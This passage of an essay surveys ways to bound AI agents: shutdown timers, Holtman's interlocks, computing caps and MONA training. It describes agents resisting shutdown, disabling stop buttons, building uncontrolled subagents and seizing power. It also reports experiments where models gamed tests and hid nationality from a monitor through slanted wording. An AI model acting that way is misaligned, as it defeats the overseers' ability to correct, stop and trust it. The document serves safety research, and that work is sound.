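The formula also implies a longest possible run. Stopping at once gives the agent at least U_min. Running until T gives it at most U_max − λT. A run can therefore be the best choice only if U_max − λT ≥ U_min, which means that

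T ≤ (U_max − U_min)/λ.

With U between 0 and 1 and a price of 0.01 an hour, the agent never chooses to run for more than 100 hours.

Usually the agent would stop well before that. Suppose, for illustration, that U, the quality of its work after T hours, is 1 − e^(−T/10), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The agent gains most by stopping after about 23 hours, when U has reached 0.9. If it had a fixed deadline of 100 hours and no penalty for time, it would have a reason to spend the other 77 hours raising U from 0.9 to 0.99995. A deadline of ten hours would stop it when U was 0.63.

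Linsefors defends penalising time as simple and neutral. To penalise an agent's impact on the world, designers have to decide which of countless possible changes count, and that is hard to do without relying on human values. Time is a single quantity, so penalising it avoids that decision. But designers still have to choose λ, and a value high enough to make any agent safe may also make it useless. The agent also still searches for the best combination of plan and stopping time, and it can do so with as little regard for harm as in any other search.

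Designers could instead penalize an agent for thinking. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) considers agents whose goals refer to their own internal workings, which is possible because those workings are part of the world. A penalty for thinking could push such an agent towards less extreme strategies, but for almost any definition of the penalty, the agent could probably avoid it by using some of the best strategies. Linsefors preferred physical time to a count of clock ticks or computing operations for a similar reason, since physical time covers both thinking and carrying out plans. An agent might still build a subagent and switch itself off early.

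### Doubts about the time and about being off

An agent can never be quite sure what time it is, which could lead to strange behaviour under the bare formula U(T) − λT. Suppose the agent has chosen to stop after 23 hours and is 99.9% sure that 23 hours have passed. If they have, its actions can no longer change the formula's value, so its choices depend entirely on the 0.1% chance that some time remains. It carries on improving U, and as that chance shrinks, it acts on increasingly unlikely hypotheses about the world.

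The shutdown timer handles this doubt better. Folding for one more step earns the laundry robot a point but risks a penalty of 200, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of missing the deadline as a result is below 0.5%. An uncertain robot therefore stops early. Even if it took far-fetched possibilities seriously, such as travelling back in time to fold more shirts, it could gain at most 10 points and would risk losing 200.

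Linsefors suggested a similar repair, which adds to the agent's score the probability that the agent is off at time T. The hard part is defining "off", especially if the definition has to include subagents.

Rewarding shutdown creates a new worry, because the agent can't be certain that its off-switch will work. The proof assumed that it could be. Cromwell's rule, a maxim in statistics, advises against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that could turn out either way. Suppose the most reliable way of shutting down still fails with probability ε. The same steps then give

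q ≤ 1/C + ε.

With C = 20 and a 1% failure rate, the robot has at most a 6% chance of staying on. The guarantee is only slightly weaker, but the robot now has a reason to set up a backup, such as a machine that would switch it off if it failed to switch itself off. To work, that machine would have to keep some control over the world after the deadline.

The argument for the timer is that the robot would usually lose more points by arranging such insurance than it would gain. A 1% chance of losing 200 points lowers the robot's expected score by 2 points, so it would give up at most 2 points for perfect insurance. For a device that halved the risk, it would give up at most 1 point, or one step of folding. In general, as long as C is below 1/ε, the expected penalty for a failed shutdown is smaller than D, the difference between doing the task perfectly and doing it as badly as possible. Designers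 should therefore avoid demanding a higher probability of shutdown than the off-switch can deliver. With C = 1,000 and the same switch, the expected penalty would be 100 points, and the robot would give up the whole task to avoid it.

The counterargument is that the agent may not have to give up any reward for insurance. If the robot has folded everything after five steps and nothing else earns points, it can use four steps for insurance without losing any reward. Similarly, an agent that finishes its work half a day early would pursue any tiny improvement it could find. This objection holds for a fixed deadline, because keeping C below 1/ε limits how much reward the agent will give up but not what it does with its spare time.

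A penalty on time helps here. In Linsefors's repaired formula, a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of being off is worth 0.01, which equals the penalty for one hour at λ = 0.01. The agent would therefore spend at most an hour on that improvement, even if it had finished its work. Another suggestion is for the agent to use as little energy as possible once its score can go no higher, but this would not apply while the agent still saw a tiny chance of improvement.

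Designers could also make the agent a *satisficer*, which accepts any plan that is good enough and so can ignore the last fraction of a percentage point of improvement. But Arbital's *Mild optimization* warns that a satisficer may build a maximiser as readily as another satisficer. A shutdown penalty might discourage this, because a maximiser would be harder to switch off reliably, but nobody has shown that the effect would be strong enough.

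Goldstein and Robinson call this kind of behaviour "entrenchment". An agent told to make at least a thousand paperclips might make a million and still keep checking, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. They suggest that goals tied to a date may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, although an agent that doubts the date could still entrench. The goal of shutting down has a further advantage, because an agent that is still thinking can be sure it hasn't shut down, and once it has, it can't go on checking.

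Before trying to shut down, an agent might fear that the attempt would fail and that people would never let it try again, so it might disempower humanity first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might thwart such a plan, and that trying to shut down would be more reliable. People who noticed the plan could also let the agent shut down at once. The reply is convincing for an agent that humans can still stop, but weaker for one that could take control quickly and with little risk, which is the kind of agent that makes shutdown a concern.

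### Haste

A time penalty rewards an agent for finishing quickly, and the quickest methods can be the most violent. Suppose an agent has to produce a widget that doesn't exist yet, and U is 1 once it does. Ordering the parts through normal channels takes two weeks, or 336 hours. At λ = 0.01 an hour, this plan scores 1 − 3.36 = −2.36, which is worse than doing nothing. If the agent could seize nuclear weapons and threaten the world until the factory's staff worked without rest, it might have the widget in 20 hours and score 0.8, with no deduction for workers who die of exhaustion.

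Lowering the time penalty λ doesn't remove the problem. At λ = 0.001, the ordinary order scores 0.664 and the threat scores 0.98. If two plans achieve the same U, the faster one scores higher at any λ above zero.

A fixed deadline creates the same pressure when it is too short for the honest method. If the agent gets credit for a widget that exists at the end of the third week, both plans earn 1 point and finishing early earns nothing extra. With a one-week deadline, only the threat earns the point. Designers can therefore prevent this kind of haste by allowing enough time for the honest method, but every extra hour also gives the agent more time to gain power.

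Linsefors suggested rewarding the agent for a state of the world that a person, shown it in advance, would judge to be no worse and in no greater danger than before. Time pressure could make the agent more honest if deceiving the judge would take longer than being honest. But hiding a toxic by-product may take an hour, while developing a clean process takes a month. The judge can also miss damage that appears only later.

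A deadline removes the incentives that an agent would get from having an unlimited future, but not those that come from its task or from other agents. An agent rewarded for imitating a person who is building a business empire still does well to act on that person's long-term ambitions. Another agent with no deadline might also offer to help the time-limited agent with today's laundry in return for access to a computer it wants next year.

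### Agents that learned a different goal

The timer's proof is about an agent that perfectly optimises the reward its designers wrote down. Small mistakes do little harm to the result. If a policy's expected score is δ points below the best possible, the same argument gives

q ≤ 1/C + δ/(CD).

For the laundry robot, a shortfall of 10 points raises the limit from 5% to 10%. But designers can measure this shortfall only in the situations they test. Training may produce an agent that pursues its own goal, and that goal may have no deadline even if the agent stops on time in every test.

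Suppose the robot's clock always showed a time between 0 and 10 minutes during training. The robot might have learned to stop by the deadline, or to stop when the display shows 10. These two rules produce the same behaviour until somebody installs a clock that counts down. Both rules are also simpler than what people want, which is for the robot to go by the real time, switch off completely, and do no harm on the way.

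Goldstein and Robinson give an example in which an agent learns to value the wrong part of shutting down. Its designers reward it each time it presses a shutdown button, and it comes to care about the pressing. It then has a reason to disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it without being switched off. Another agent might learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, which requires being turned back on each time. They suggest building the shutdown goal more deeply into the learning process, for instance by making all rewards negative so that only shutdown ends the losses. They accept that an agent may still learn a goal its designers did not intend.

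A more direct approach is to include the deadline in training. Designers could number the training episodes, show the agent the current number, make rewards negative after a certain episode, and give the agent a way to shut itself down. Since an agent learns nothing more from a run after it shuts down, the training would use simulations or many separate runs. As with myopic training, though, the resulting agent may not care about the deadline itself.

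## Limits on computing and power

How much an agent can do before a deadline depends on its computing power, money and tools, so designers can limit these too. They can cap the computation the agent uses for each decision or over a whole run, or cap its money or tools. They can also try to cap the agent's power, meaning how well it could achieve its goals with everything it has.

### What each cap bounds

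A cap on computation per decision limits how many plans the agent can compare before it acts. The laundry robot might have time to consider only three ways of drying a wet shirt, including hanging it over a gas heater. A longer search might have found a better method or revealed the risk of fire. The cap therefore limits how good the plan is, but not how large its effects are. It does make elaborate schemes harder to find, such as a long sequence of steps for getting past a guard.

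An agent limited to one second of computation per decision can spend up to 86,400 seconds a day on a single problem if it can keep notes from one decision to the next. A cap on total computation prevents this, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with its conclusions, since sending a payment takes almost no computation whether the amount is $10 or $10 million.

A spending cap limits what the agent can buy, but not what it can get for free, for example by persuading somebody to help. Taking away a tool rules out whatever the agent can do only with that tool. Removing a tool works well for a welding torch but less well for a web browser, which gives access to many other tools.

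All of these caps limit the inputs to an agent's work. A cap on power is meant to limit the effects the agent could have, so designers need a way to measure power.

### Holtman's interlocks

Holtman proposes such a measure in a second design, an agent with three *safety interlocks*. An interlock stops a machine under certain conditions, as when a microwave oven switches off because somebody opens the door. Holtman's agent stops permanently when any one of these things happens:

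1. Somebody presses its stop button.
2. It has run for more than T_max steps. This is a safeguard in case its overseers can no longer act.
3. Its expected utility, U_p, rises above a maximum, U_max.

U_p is the total discounted reward that the agent expects from its best plan. Holtman treats it as a measure of power because it rises when the agent gains intelligence, money or machines. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips per step and gets a point for each. With a discount factor of 0.99, U_p is 1,000. The agent then discovers that it could stop making paperclips for 30 steps to build a factory, and make 50 per step from then on. That plan is worth about 3,700 points, so if U_max is 2,000, the agent stops before it starts building.

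This cap could also stop the earlier agent that upgrades itself in small stages. Each of its ten-step plans looked modest, but the reward it expected from them rose from 10.5 points at the start to about 120 after six upgrades. With U_max at 110, the agent would stop after those six upgrades, with 11 times its original output instead of 58 times.

### Why the agent doesn't plan around them

The interlocks work in the real world, but Holtman leaves them out of the planning world, the agent's model of the future. In that model, pressing the stop button does nothing, the time limit never arrives and no amount of power exceeds the limit. The agent may foresee somebody pressing the button, but it expects to carry on working afterwards. It would gain nothing by guarding the button, so it has no direct reason to try.

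Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent will remove the interlocks once it notices that they reduce its reward, saying that this confuses two agents. The agent in the planning world has the reward function, but nothing in that world can stop it. The agent in the real world only carries out the actions that the planning produces. This reply is convincing for a system built exactly to the design, but less so for one that acquired its goals in training, because nobody has checked that its plans ignore the interlocks.

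Unlike a shutdown timer built into the agent's goal, the time limit T_max gives the agent no reason to finish and switch off. Holtman's agent plans as if it will run forever, so it might begin a ten-year construction project the day before it stops. After T_max, it does nothing by default, even if it is holding a hot iron. Holtman notes that designers could have it follow a prepared shutdown routine instead.

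The agent can also have indirect reasons to interfere with the button. In Holtman's example, an agent that wants paperclips considers threatening to kill everyone who won't help make them. In the planning world the button does nothing, but the people there may not know that. They are more likely to give in if the agent has blocked their access to the button, so the agent may plan to do that first.

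If the overseers always reach the button first in the agent's model, the agent gains nothing by trying. If the agent has a good chance of winning the race, the third interlock stops it before the first step only if the plan would produce enough paperclips to push U_p above U_max. Otherwise the agent has become unsafe, as Holtman accepts.

The agent might also damage an interlock because it wants the metal, because its model of the world is wrong, or because it tries a random action to learn. For the first case, Holtman proposes putting a supply of scrap metal near the factory and the controls far away from it. He thinks no technique can eliminate all these risks, so a powerful agent needs several independent safeguards.

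### Choosing the maximum

An agent that gets its reward from a paperclip counter could tamper with the counter to make it show an enormous number. The third interlock would stop the agent as soon as it found a plausible way to do this. To make tampering less attractive, Holtman suggests capping the reward at, say, 5,000 points per step, a high estimate of what honest work could achieve. With a discount factor of 0.99, no plan can then be worth more than 500,000 points.

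But that ceiling also applies to U_p. If U_max is 500,000 or more, the third interlock can never trigger. Designers therefore must set U_max below the ceiling but above what ordinary work earns, and for some tasks there is little room between the two. A laundry robot that can earn at most 10 points might expect 9 from ordinary folding and 9.9 after seizing the town's power grid. Power that doesn't help with folding wouldn't raise U_p at all, because U_p measures how well an agent can achieve its own goal, not how much harm it could do.

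Holtman also proposes a decoy for agents that find a way past the sensors protecting their hardware. Pressing a special button earns the agent more than any tampering could, and the button has weaker protection than the hardware. An agent with limited resources that could get past the sensors would go for the button first. Pressing it stops the agent, which doesn't expect this because the world it plans in has no interlocks.

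U_p also covers subagents, because the plan's value includes any reward they would bring in. If the agent and its planned subagents would be too powerful together, the agent stops before it can finish building the first one. But if their combined power passes U_max only after a subagent has started, the interlock stops the main agent while the subagent keeps running. The subagent probably has no interlocks of its own, because adding them would not have earned the main agent any reward. In 2021 Holtman described the general problem of stopping subagents in an emergency as unsolved.

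### Why a capped agent may want more computing

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent that models the effects of its own limits will try to reduce them by gaining computing power. In his framework, an agent predicts its surroundings from a record of everything it has observed and done. The computing power needed for the best prediction grows exponentially with the length of that record, so any real agent has to approximate. More computing power would improve its approximations and so help it get more of what it wants.

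Standard planning equations can't represent the benefit of more computing power. They evaluate every action with the agent's present model of the world, so they can't account for a later model being more accurate. The agent also can't work out what it would conclude with a bigger computer, because that would take the bigger computer. Hibbard's solution is for the agent to work out how much value followed each of its past actions and learn to predict such values. If it did better after previous additions of memory, it can expect the next one to help too.

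Designers could leave out this self-model, and Holtman's agents don't use one when they plan. But an agent without one could still learn that faster computers help factories make more paperclips. A language model is trained on many descriptions of what extra computing can do, so it hardly needs a record of its own upgrades to learn that computing is useful.

Competition strengthens the incentive. Hibbard simulated a game in which two players each place a coin heads or tails up. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a player that can predict its opponent always wins. Each player made its predictions with a lookup table that grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player ended up with all the resources and the other could never recover. The game became stable when the players chose at random more often, and a player that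 chooses entirely at random wins half the time however much computing its opponent has. Few real contests have such an easy defence, so a company whose trading agent keeps losing to less restricted rivals has a reason to raise the agent's cap.

### Scarcity and risk

A tight budget can also change which risks an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards add to or subtract from a budget. An agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero. It cannot lose more than it has left, so somebody else bears any further loss.

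In one of their examples, the budget is a user's patience with an AI assistant. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The assistant can choose among three responses:

| Response | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward in the last round with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
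| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But when the assistant has 10 points left in the last round, a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20, because it can only lose 10. It therefore chooses the very detailed answer, which is less likely to fail but loses much more if it does.

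Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget always chooses the action with the best average result. With a small budget, it tends to play safe when many rounds remain, because running out early would make it miss the rest, and to gamble when few remain. Combining a short horizon with a tight budget can therefore make an agent reckless, even though each limit seems cautious on its own.

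Raising the penalty for the worst result doesn't help, because losses beyond the agent's budget don't reduce its reward. Increasing the reward for a safe alternative, such as asking for more detail, can work, but only if that alternative never leads to the bad result. Where designers can count losses beyond the budget in the agent's reward, doing so removes this particular reason to gamble.

An informal test with language models produced the same pattern. Each model started with $1 and could choose a coin that always paid $1 or one that was equally likely to win or lose $10. With three rounds to play, the risky coin is the better first choice, because the player can lose only $1. Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it when they had time to think. They chose the safe coin when told to answer quickly, and so did two models without extended reasoning.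 With ten rounds to play, all five chose the safe coin. The paper presents this as an illustration, not statistical evidence, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result suggests that better reasoning can make this problem worse.

The theorems are about budgets that an agent can refill by doing well, such as a trading account. They don't directly cover an allowance of computing time that only runs down.

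### What a fixed budget buys

A cap that is tight today may be loose in a few years, because AI systems are getting more done with the same allowance. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates as of 6 October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had one of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

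METR published an update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder to measure. METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, but recently they have doubled closer to every four. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and shows that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

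Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models can handle only much shorter tasks. He also writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His objection is plausible for messy office work, but many jobs resemble METR's tasks because a computer can check the result.

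Jarred Sumner's work on Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was one such job. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. *The Rustification of Bun* puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, which is probably less than a year's pay for such a team. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. But the new version had to pass Bun's existing tests, and Willison (2026), a programmer who examined a released copy of Claude's coding tool, concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

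Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once. If all of them had worked for the full 11 days, they would have done 704 agent-days of work, or nearly two years' worth. An 11-day deadline therefore does little to limit the total amount of work unless the number of copies is also limited. Sumner capped the memory and processor time that Bun's tests could use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

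A model with a longer time horizon can achieve more within a fixed allowance of days or attempts. It doesn't necessarily achieve more per dollar, because a newer model might cost more to run. If the price of a given ability also falls, a fixed sum of money can achieve more too.

### How fast to tighten a cap

Suppose the work that an agent gets out of each unit of its budget doubles every d months. To keep the total constant, designers would have to reduce the budget B over time according to

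B(t) = B₀ × 2^(−t/d),

where B₀ is the budget at the start and t is the number of months since then. If d is four months, roughly the recent pace on METR's chart, the budget has to shrink to an eighth each year. A ten-minute allowance would become 75 seconds after one year and about nine seconds after two. METR's chart measures the length of tasks and not the work done per unit of budget, so four months is only a rough guide.

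In the long run, errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in the starting horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon error of that size would put the schedule about five months ahead or behind, but the effect of a 10% error in the doubling time grows over time. After three years, the budget should be 1/512 of the original if the doubling time is 4 months, 1/290 if it is 4.4 months, and 1/1,024 if it is 3.6 months.

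A steady rate of doubling may also hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates that tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

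Safety depends on the resources needed to do serious harm, which may not fall at the same rate as those needed for ordinary work. An attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once, while people who rely on an agent for useful work want it to succeed nearly every time. In Metavert's figures, the 50% horizon rose by a factor of about 2.4 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. These estimates are too uncertain to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, a schedule based on reliable work would tighten the limits too slowly.

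A computing budget can allow useful work and prevent harm only while the harm takes more computing. If the computing needed for both falls at the same rate, a schedule that lowers the budget to match keeps the agent only as useful as it was at the start, and its owners give up everything they would have gained from better models. The gap could also close, because models are improving quickly at tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer, while much of the work people want from them requires judgment. If a break-in comes to need less computing than the useful work, any budget large enough for the work will also allow the break-in.

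Holtman's cap on power would not need the same schedule, because U_p rises automatically when an agent can do more with the same resources. But the cap requires an agent that calculates the value of its plans in a form others can read. A language model that writes and runs code doesn't normally produce such a value, so its overseers would have to estimate its power from tests like METR's.

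## Training and decision rules that ignore the future

Holtman's short-horizon agent and his interlocks both depend on a planner that designers can inspect and edit. Developers don't write a language model's planner by hand; the model learns its goals and habits in training. To make it ignore the future, they must either train it to be short-sighted or get it to follow a decision rule that leaves the future out.

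Myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic reasoning. Developers control the rewards, but they have to infer the reasoning from what the agent does. Even plain language models write coherent paragraphs, though their basic training scores them on one word or word fragment at a time.

### A game against one's predecessor

A game from *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the difference easy to see. In every episode, one instance of an agent faces a button. If it presses, it gets 1 point and the instance in the next episode loses 10. If it refrains, nothing happens. Each instance's score therefore depends on its own choice and its predecessor's:

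| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | 1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Pressing the button earns an agent one more point than refraining, whatever its predecessor did, so an agent that cares only about the present episode should press. But if every instance presses, each one after the first loses ten points because of its predecessor's press and scores −9. If they all refrain, each scores 0. Designers who want a myopic agent still hope to see it press, because refraining gives up reward now for reward later. A model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal after release makes the same kind of trade.

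*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests an agent in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each round, the agent plays against its own past self. The discount factor is 0, and the agent passes the test if it always defects.

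Ordinary learning methods passed the test, but *population-based training* sometimes failed. This method trains several learners side by side and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to the settings that control how each one learns. In the button game, a learner that always presses scores −9 per round and one that never presses scores 0, so the comparison favours the one that never presses, even though no step of the training rewarded it for refraining.

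Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, also failed in some runs. The button game suggests how this can happen. When a learner presses many times in a row, it mostly receives −9 after each press, and when it refrains many times in a row, it mostly receives 0. If it averages these results, refraining looks better, even though pressing would have earned one more point in every round.

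Krueger and colleagues found the same effect of selection in a prediction task. The system guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is 0 for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. This adds at least 0.25 to its squared error now but reduces its error later. Systems trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this, while those trained with population-based training often did. In a simulated news feed, recommenders trained with population-based training changed their users' interests sooner, faster and further than those trained without it.

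Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping* as a remedy, moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner holds back to improve later results, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons, the next comparison comes before any learner returns to a copy it has prepared. Context swapping worked in the two simple tests but not in the simulated news feed.

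A discount factor of 0 in the training code therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Developers also have to check every other process that selects which versions of an agent to keep, including their own decisions. In the earlier example, the developers kept whichever version of a money-making agent earned more over 100 days, which was a manual form of the selection that population-based training automates.

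### MONA

A system that learns only from immediate reward also lacks the foresight that most useful work needs. Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) gets that foresight from an overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired series of steps, at least two of which are necessary.

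Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. MONA drops the second term and substitutes the overseer's judgment:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In practice, the training program splits a finished run into single steps, adds each step's approval to its reward and treats each step as a complete episode.

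Suppose an agent smears a camera lens so that sloppy work will later pass the camera's check. Ordinary training reinforces the smearing when the sloppy work is rewarded. Under MONA, the smearing earns only the approval the overseer gives that step. This discourages it as long as it looks less useful to the overseer than an honest step, even if the overseer doesn't recognize the plan. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

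### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the coding experiment, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. During training, the developers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to show much improvement. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

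After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write tests that an incorrect program could pass. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

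The second experiment used invented applications for a $5,000 loan. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The right decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one, which matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that went by cash flow alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

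The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. At first, the ordinary model's slanted summaries worked about as well on an untrained copy of the model as on the model itself. Later, its summary and decision steps became better adapted to each other, and its own decision step used the summaries more effectively than the copy did.

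In one run, the developers accidentally gave the monitor's penalty the wrong sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary learner still hid the information in its tone, which showed that the monitor hardly mattered. Presumably the model tended not to mention nationality from the start.

The third setting is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the intended result is one box and 1 point. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that did the task honestly, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. The agent didn't learn to block the camera with a horizon of one step, but it did with longer horizons. With noisier approval, the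 agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

In one variant, the agent started with a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA stopped the cheating. In another, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. Outside a toy grid, nobody knows in advance how many steps cheating will take.

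Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried hints and coded bids but never settled into collusion under ordinary training or MONA, so the experiment was inconclusive. The published evidence for MONA is therefore about a single agent cooperating with its own later steps.

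### Where the approval comes from

In June 2025 the podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA model in the coding experiment didn't write trivial tests. If the first step earns points only for correct tests, trivial ones score as well as thorough ones. Lindner thought the model scoring the tests probably also rated thorough ones slightly higher, though nobody had run the experiment with a pure correctness score. So MONA removes the incentive to cheat, but something else has to favour honest work, either the overseer's preferences or the model's initial tendencies.

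MONA also doesn't help with cheating that takes a single step. In the coding experiment, a model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty on long programs mostly prevented this. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough that an overseer can judge each one and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in any one of them.

The method fails if the approval depends on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan case and used the copy's result as the approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would decide by nationality. The safest approval is based on whether the step would help the overseer finish the task in the overseer's own way, but it is also the most restrictive. At the other extreme, if the overseer waits for the final result and credits each step accordingly,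 the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Approval can also depend on outcomes indirectly, through the overseer's forecasts. Richard Ngo had raised this problem in 2020. An overseer who reads the opening of a novel might approve it after correctly predicting that the book will sell, without noticing that it will sell because it is effective propaganda. Lindner replied that training is unlikely to find such plans, because their early steps would have to look good for some other reason. Filan was less reassured, because an agent could stumble on a small step in the wrong direction and then receive a little more approval for each further one. In Filan's view, an overseer who foresees either nothing or everything is safe, and the danger comes from foreseeing the good result but not how the agent gets it.

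In Filan's example of delegation, an AI proposes to start another optimiser, such as a program or a company, and give it a sensible goal. The overseer approves because the optimiser will probably achieve the goal, even though the overseer can't work out how. Lindner agreed that the approval then depends on the expected outcome again. A rule against approving new optimisers would help only if overseers could recognise them, and Filan pointed out that even talking to a friend starts a kind of optimiser.

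How much ability an agent loses under MONA depends on the overseer's judgment. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect by taking over after each action, an agent that maximises MONA's objective does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the value of the best possible continuation, the agent is optimal. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, and Lindner said he has found this with research proposals. So MONA might produce an agent well above human level, but it won't teach the agent a strategy whose value no overseer can see.

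Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted the example because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with a good amateur's judgment as the approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. That would show how much performance MONA gives up. The published experiments don't measure this, because in the coding task the measured reward was wrong and MONA produced better programs. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

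### Cooperation by reasoning

Even with the incentives removed from training, an agent can still reason its way to cooperating with other instances. Like the daily copies of the money-making agent, instances in the button game can cooperate if each treats its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's. An identical predecessor almost certainly made the same choice, so an instance can expect 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses and 0 if it refrains. This reasoning is known as *superrationality*. Each instance refrains only to improve its own expected score, but they all behave as if they cared about the future.

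The instances don't have to be identical. Let p be the probability that the predecessor made the same choice. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10p and refraining −10(1 − p), so refraining is better whenever p is above 0.55. Two versions of a model would need to agree only slightly more often than chance.

The argument requires the instances to have some uncertainty about their positions in the sequence. An instance that knows it is first has no predecessor and should press. If the second instance knows this, it learns nothing about the first one's choice from its own, so it should press too, and the same reasoning applies to each later instance. This reasoning can't start if the instances can't tell their positions apart.

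Uncertainty can also lead to restraint without any reasoning about copies. In a variant of the game, pressing takes 10 points from every instance after step 1,000. An instance will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of them, because it expects to lose more than the one point it gains. By the same logic, a model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave well just in case.

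### A deliberately dumb decision theory

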